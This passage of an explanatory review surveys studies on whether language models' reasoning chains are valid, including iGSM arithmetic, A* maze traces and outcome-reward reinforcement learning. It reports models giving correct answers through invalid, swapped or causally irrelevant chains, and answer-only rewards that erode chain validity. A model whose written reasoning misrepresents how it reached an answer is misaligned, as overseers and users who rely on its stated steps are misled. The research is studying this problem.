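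A general tendency to answer "no" could produce part of the same pattern. A model that rejects most inferences will also reject its own bad ones, without detecting the errors in them. DeepSeek-V3 rejected nearly every proof in the checking task, so it would look unstable for this reason alone. The finding is therefore most convincing for models that also accept sound inferences presented in isolation.

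If a model can spot its own bad steps one at a time, showing it each step separately could catch errors that it would miss in a complete proof.

### One claim at a time

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires much less formality. It uses logic puzzles, such as one where three people each own a different pet. The model writes one claim per turn in a fixed format, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat". A program checks the claim, fills in what follows from it (nobody else owns the cat), and reports any contradiction.

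*SymStep*'s check is weaker than those of MATP and PROOFGRID because the program only tests whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, not whether the clues imply it. If nothing so far rules out that Alice owns the cat, the model can make this up and the program will accept it. *SymStep* can therefore help a model find a solution, but accepting every claim doesn't prove that the solution follows from the clues.

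Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, solved 12 of 14 puzzles with this method. It solved all 14 when the program also pointed out which open question had the fewest remaining answers. In a separate comparison, hints without checking gave 100% and checking without hints gave 72%. Like InstructGPT on PRONTOQA, the model seems to have had more trouble choosing the next step than making individual deductions. The sets of puzzles are small, though, and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved 0 of 14, which is suspiciously low for a set that includes four easy puzzles. Usmanova and colleagues say they need to redo the comparison figures for a larger Claude model because of a fault in the program that read the answers.

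### Choosing between translation and formal output

Translation applies more widely because it can check chains that a model wrote for its own use or for a human reader, including chains that already exist. PROOFGRID can only test proofs that a model is asked to write in NDL, and its problems have to fit the simple logics that it uses. A model may also reason at length in ordinary language before it writes the formal proof. The checker examines only the proof, so a correct proof doesn't show that the reasoning before it was sound.

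Formal output makes a checker's verdicts easier to trust. When PROOFGRID's checker rejects a step, anyone can look up the rule and see why, and running the checker again gives the same result. A step that MATP rejects may be wrong, or GPT-4o may have mistranslated it, and someone has to read both the step and the translation to find out. But formal output also requires the model to write the proof language correctly, a skill that has little to do with logic. The 19-point average gap between PROOFGRID's two checkers suggests how much this can matter, even in a language designed to be simple.

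A tester checking free-text answers to PRONTOQA questions could avoid much of the translation problem. The generator already has the exact formula for every sentence in the context, so only the model's own sentences need translating. The prover could then work from premises known to be correct, and a disagreement with the label would no longer be a reason to translate everything again. The tester can also measure the translator's error rate beforehand, using sentences from the stored proofs, whose formulas are known.

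## How often correct answers come with invalid reasoning

When a small model solves a problem like those in its training data, its reasoning chain is usually valid too. On harder problems, many of its correct answers come with invalid chains. Two studies, both co-authored by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, measured this by training models from scratch on artificial problems. A program can check the chains for these problems directly, which avoids the translation errors that affect MATP.

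### Word problems with known dependencies

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems, such as this reworded example: "Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does each salt marsh have?"

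The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 22, like the hours on a clock. For example, 21 + 18 is 16. The correct chain defines one quantity at a time:

| Quantity | Symbol | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ilea in each manatee | w | given | 18 |
| manatees in each salt marsh | A | 3 + w | 21 |
| salivary glands in each manatee | Q | A | 21 |
| organs in each manatee | m | Q + w | 16 |
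| organs in each salt marsh | z | A × m | 14 |

This problem takes five operations, one per row. The walruses are irrelevant, and the solver has to realize that a manatee's organs are its ilea and salivary glands together.

The checker accepts a chain if and only if it defines every symbol before using it, calculates each quantity from exactly the right inputs, makes no arithmetic mistakes, and ends with the quantity in the question. A chain that used A + w for the manatee's organs would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.

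Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. Every chain in the training data was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid chain | Invalid chains that pass all checks of syntax and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
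| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 of 256 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 of 750 |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid chains look fine until they are compared with the problem. The error is usually a step that used the wrong quantity. Most of the others had faulty notation. In one, the model defined a lowercase u and later wrote a capital U. A more lenient checker, like the one in PROOFGRID, might have accepted some of these. Without the chains that failed on syntax, the share of correct answers with an invalid chain would be about 16%.

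On problems with 23 operations, 377 chains used a wrong input but still reached the correct answer, mostly by luck. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result. In another 119, a later step multiplied the error by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because it has only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are zero. With ordinary numbers, more of these errors would have produced wrong answers, so a smaller share of the correct answers would have had invalid chains.

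The checker can also pass chains it should reject, because it doesn't check which operation combines two quantities. In one problem, the model had to find the total number of bones in an area with geckos, crocodiles and lizards. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. Its chain passed because it used the right six quantities and had no arithmetic mistakes, but the answer was 22 instead of 20. At 23 operations, 109 chains with wrong answers passed the checker.

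Valid chains were still more likely to reach a correct answer. At 23 operations, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid chains.

The 31.6% share was fairly stable when Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training. A second model answered only 47% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58% for the first, but about 32% of its correct answers also had invalid chains. Training for twice as long lowered the share to about 29%. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, had used the same recipe to train a model that none of these matched. It reportedly gave both a correct answer and a valid chain on 76.8% of the hardest problems, so at most 23% of its correct answers had invalid chains.

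### Finding a path through a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reported a similar decline on a very different task, finding a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning chains in the training data were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and always explores the one with the lowest total of steps from the start plus estimated steps remaining.

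In the record, "create" means that A* puts a cell on the open list, and "close" means that it explores the cell and takes it off the list. Here is an invented record for a corridor of three cells, from the start at (0, 0) to the goal at (2, 0):

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 1 0 c1 c1
close  1 0 c1 c1
create 2 0 c2 c0
close  2 0 c2 c0
```

The first two numbers in each line are the cell's position. The other two are the steps taken so far and the estimated steps remaining.

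A validator repeats these operations and rejects the chain at the first illegal one, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a chain whose search leads to a different path from the model's answer. If the third line above were missing, the chain would fail even though the path was right. But neither the search nor the path has to be the most efficient.

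In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* records were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer records.

| Length of the A* record | Correct paths | Valid chains among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
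| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last row covers 500 mazes. The model found a correct path in 81 of them, and 42 of those (51.8%) had valid chains. With so few correct paths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 62%, but the drop from 87.9% is still clear.

A single error can make a chain this long invalid. If each line takes five tokens, a record of 4,250 tokens has about 850 lines. If errors were independent, the model would have to get more than 99.9% of the lines right for half of these chains to have no errors. The validator reports only the first error, so the results don't show whether the invalid chains were almost correct or bore little relation to the maze.

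### When training rewards only the answer

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning makes chains more valid. They took models trained on 500,000 mazes with correct A* records and trained them further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths regardless of the chain.

One model had learned from mazes without loops, where only one route connects any two cells. The other had learned from grids with walls scattered at random, which can have several routes to the goal. The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the previous two.

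| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct paths | Valid chains among correct paths | Correct path and valid chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | without loops | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 78% → 88% |
| scattered walls | without loops | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36% → 33% |
| scattered walls | scattered walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |

The model trained on scattered walls solved many more mazes, but the number it solved with a valid chain fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from correct paths with invalid chains. Its most common error became closing a cell that was not on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of all its chains.

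The difference may arise because a grid with several routes offers more ways to reach the goal without an exact search. The reward is the same whether the recorded search found the path or the model reached it in some other way. But the evidence for a large drop in validity comes mainly from one model. A second model with a different random starting point has a listed validity of 42.6% before any reinforcement learning. That is probably a share of all mazes, because it is just below the model's accuracy of 43.3%. If so, about 98% of its correct paths had valid chains.

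Experiments with mixed training data suggest that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever kind of chain the model already writes. When a quarter of the training chains came from the wrong maze, the share of correct paths with valid chains rose from 85% to 92% during reinforcement learning. When three-quarters came from the wrong maze, that share fell from 30% to 13%. Accuracy rose by at least 17 percentage points in both cases.

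Rewarding correct answers can also undo some of the damage from bad training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division. After training on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. When all the solutions contained errors, it solved 13.8% on average. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then brought both scores to about 60%.

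Starting with even eight nonsensical examples, such as one in which 655 + 115 equals 26, raised the model's score after reinforcement learning from 35.0% to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the first stage of training mainly teaches the model how to lay out a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. These scores measure only whether answers are correct, so they don't show how many of the trained model's reasoning chains were valid.

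Jonathan Uesato and colleagues did examine the steps in another GSM8K experiment, as Puduppully and colleagues recount. They had people mark the errors in solutions from models trained with feedback on either answers or steps. Both types of feedback led to about the same number of wrong answers, but the models trained with feedback on answers reached more of their correct answers through wrong steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that later studies have almost always rewarded only the final answer. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

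### Training on chains from the wrong problem

To test whether a model benefits from the meaning of its training chains, both teams also paired each problem and its correct answer with the chain from a different problem.

A model trained this way on iGSM learned to write irrelevant reasoning chains. In one problem, each bass has 11 of one bone and each shark has the same number of another, and the task is to find how many bones each shark has. The model wrote a chain about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, in which every quantity was zero, and then gave the correct answer, 11.

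The table compares models trained on answers alone, on swapped chains, or on correct chains. Qwen3-8B is a larger model that was pretrained on ordinary text and then trained further on maze searches described in English.

| Test | No chain | Swapped chains | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, mazes like those in training | 10.0% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes like those in training | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
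| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 81.7% | 100% |
| iGSM, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 19.9% | 98.8% |
| iGSM, 23 operations | 17.7% | 17.4% | 58.0% |

The small maze models did as well or better with swapped chains as with correct ones. The gap was largest for models trained on scattered walls. On similar grids, the model with swapped chains found a correct path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct chains. Valmeekam and colleagues got both results again when they repeated the training from a different random starting point.

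On iGSM, swapped chains did not help. The 81.7% score is high only because many of the test problems are short enough for a model to solve without a useful chain. The model solved nearly all problems of up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. A program that always answered "0" would get about 15% right, so the scores near 17% show almost no ability.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differ in layout but stay on a grid of the same size, while harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write down an intermediate result, and a chain swapped in from another problem gives it nowhere to record the results it needs. This explains the collapse on iGSM, but not why swapped chains raised the small maze model from 10% to 83%. The model may have learned from general information about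 the grid that those chains still contained, such as which cells are next to each other.

The Qwen3-8B results are also evidence against a general advantage for swapped chains. Training on answers alone did slightly better than training on swapped chains, and correct chains did much better than either on the mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with the small-model results, because swapped chains still greatly improved on the untrained model's 1.3%. For this model, though, that improvement seems to have come from practice with mazes and answers.

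Puduppully and colleagues also tried a milder kind of damage, scrambling the tokens in only the first part of each iGSM chain. The models learned to begin with gibberish such as "='s Man. 21. w 18;" and then write normal sentences, so none of their chains passed the checker.

With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, the model did as well as one trained on clean chains on problems of 23 operations (60.1% and 58.0%, respectively). With 30% scrambled, it solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, compared with 18.0% for a model that wrote no chain. But the scrambled sentences contain the same names and values as a correct chain, so the model may still be recording real intermediate results in an order no reader can follow.

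All these experiments show that a chain can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation. In the maze results, a chain can improve accuracy even if it isn't about the problem, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses what its chain states. But the iGSM results show that content can matter a great deal, so we can't conclude that any consistent text would work. Content probably matters most when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model can take without writing.

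### Should anyone read a chain as thinking?

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the maze results as part of its evidence. It argues that people should not treat the text before an answer as a record of how the model found it. A model trained on human writing will imitate the way people explain their work, so phrases like "aha" or "wait a minute" need not mean that it has had an insight or a doubt. Training that rewards only answers does not directly reward keeping the text meaningful.

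Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments with Llama and Qwen models further trained on question answering. Models trained on incorrect chains with correct answers did better than those trained on correct chains. In another study, showing people a model's chain or a summary of it made them more likely to trust the answer, right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore advise users to verify the answer itself rather than rely on a plausible chain.

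They claim only that a reader can't count on a chain's ordinary meaning to explain the answer, which is narrower than the title may suggest. They accept that a chain may happen to make sense, and they don't object to research on how the text helps the model. The experiments support the claim as a warning, but they show what can happen under certain kinds of training, not how often it happens in the models people use.

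Nwadike and colleagues defend using chains as evidence, though not as a transcript of thought. They compare a model's chain with Stephen Hawking's speech device. Losing his speech did not reduce his ability to reason, but without the device nobody else could have followed or checked his reasoning. Outside researchers usually can't examine a commercial model's internal workings, so its written steps are the most practical thing to assess.

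They also point out that intermediate steps are often useful in themselves. A student may learn from them, a programmer may use them to find a mistake, and an AI agent may act on one before it reaches its final answer. In each case, a wrong step can do harm even if the answer is right, whatever computation produced it. The iGSM results strengthen this argument for checking steps directly, because a correct answer was a poor guarantee of valid steps on the hardest problems.

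Valid chains are better evidence that a model has an ability than invalid chains are that it lacks one, because a model that writes invalid chains may still be computing something useful, as the scrambled chains suggest.

Even a valid chain can make a model look more capable than it is. Ye and colleagues found that their iGSM models calculated only the quantities they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training question asked for the final quantity, the one that no other quantity depends on, so a model that always worked towards it would appear to be choosing its steps to fit the question.

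Puduppully and colleagues tested this by asking about a different quantity in the same problem. Asking only about salivary glands in the manatee example, for instance, would make the last two rows of the chain unnecessary. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the original final quantity, so the model was partly following a habit. The researchers conclude that the model fails this test of avoiding unnecessary steps, but that seems too strong, since more than 90% of correct solutions still had none. The models may have learned both to select relevant quantities and to work towards the end of the problem.

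### Whether the answer depends on the chain

A valid chain is not necessarily faithful, since the model's answer may have been determined before it wrote the chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a chain affects the answer. They cut the chain off at successive points, had the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain. If the probability is nearly the same at every cut, the answer was in effect determined before the model wrote the chain.

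One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers. The chain of thought's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the tasks and was close to zero on 18 by the end of training. The study also measured how well another model could work out the answer from the chain alone, and this fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

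On tasks where the chain had little influence on the answer, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much. Many of these tasks didn't require a written chain. This fits the iGSM results, where models could solve short problems with a useless chain but needed a meaningful one for long problems. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies: a small amount of training on good chains beforehand and an extra reward for chains that influence the answer. The reward made the chains more influential and informative without lowering accuracy.

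In an earlier study, *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked inside Meta's Llama-2 7B as it worked on PRONTOQA-style questions. In a typical question, the model had to determine whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, all lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. The researchers divided the reasoning chain into ten small tasks, such as choosing which fact to use, copying it from the question, or concluding that Max is a tumpus.

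Dutta and colleagues concentrated on the attention heads of Llama-2 7B, which carry information from one place in the text to another. The model has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. For each task, they first switched off several hundred less important heads, after which the model could still solve about 90% of the cases it had solved before. They then looked for the heads that supplied the next word of the chain and traced where those heads got it.

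Several attention heads supplied the same word at once, some taking it from the question, some from the chain the model had already written, and some from the solved examples in the prompt. When the model copied a fact, it relied mainly on the question. When it drew a conclusion such as "Max is a tumpus", it also used words from its own chain. The solved examples were the wrong source, because the same invented word can have a different role there, but fewer heads used them as the chain went on.

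On these questions, Llama-2 7B used earlier steps in its chain to produce later ones, but it also drew on other sources. A correct step may be partly inferred from the sentence before it and partly read directly from the question. Both processes can produce the same word, so PRONTOQA's checker can't distinguish them.

The study has clear limits. As described in the paper, the ten tasks end with "bright" in the sentence "Max is bright", so they cover writing the chain but not choosing between "True" and "False". Dutta and colleagues examined short questions with a fixed style of answer and did not study the model's other main components, which store much of its factual knowledge. They expect free-form reasoning to involve more complex mechanisms. Switching components off is also an imperfect test, because other parts of a large model often compensate.

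### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to leading models. Their models were smaller and were trained on only one task in one notation, with no ordinary text. A model with broader training might detect or correct a step that uses the wrong quantity. The percentages also depend on details of the task, such as how often a calculation comes out as zero.

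The evidence that validity declines on unfamiliar problems is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. The decline appeared in both arithmetic and mazes, and also in Qwen3-8B. After that model was trained on correct chains, all of its correct paths on the three kinds of maze without loops had valid chains. On two kinds of grid with loops, only 33.7% and 6.6% of its correct paths had valid chains, although the second figure is based on about 60 correct paths.

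Results on easy problems are therefore weak evidence about hard ones. Over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's chains on four-hop PRONTOQA-OOD questions were fully valid according to MATP, but these questions are easy for it. The small iGSM model did even better on problems within its training range, where almost every correct answer had a valid chain. Its chains were valid less often only on problems beyond that range.

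Evidence from harder problems is more encouraging, though limited. In a study of physics problems by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 solutions reached the correct answer despite an error in their reasoning, and only two of these lacked a valid argument for the answer. The iGSM checker would probably also have rejected many of the other 22, because it allows no errors, even those that don't affect the result. Comparing small and large models would require the same standard for both.

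It would also need a way to tell which problems are unfamiliar to a large model. Puduppully and colleagues knew that their model had never trained on a problem with more than 15 operations. Outside researchers don't have this information about the leading commercial models, so they can't easily say at what point problems become unfamiliar and validity should start to drop.
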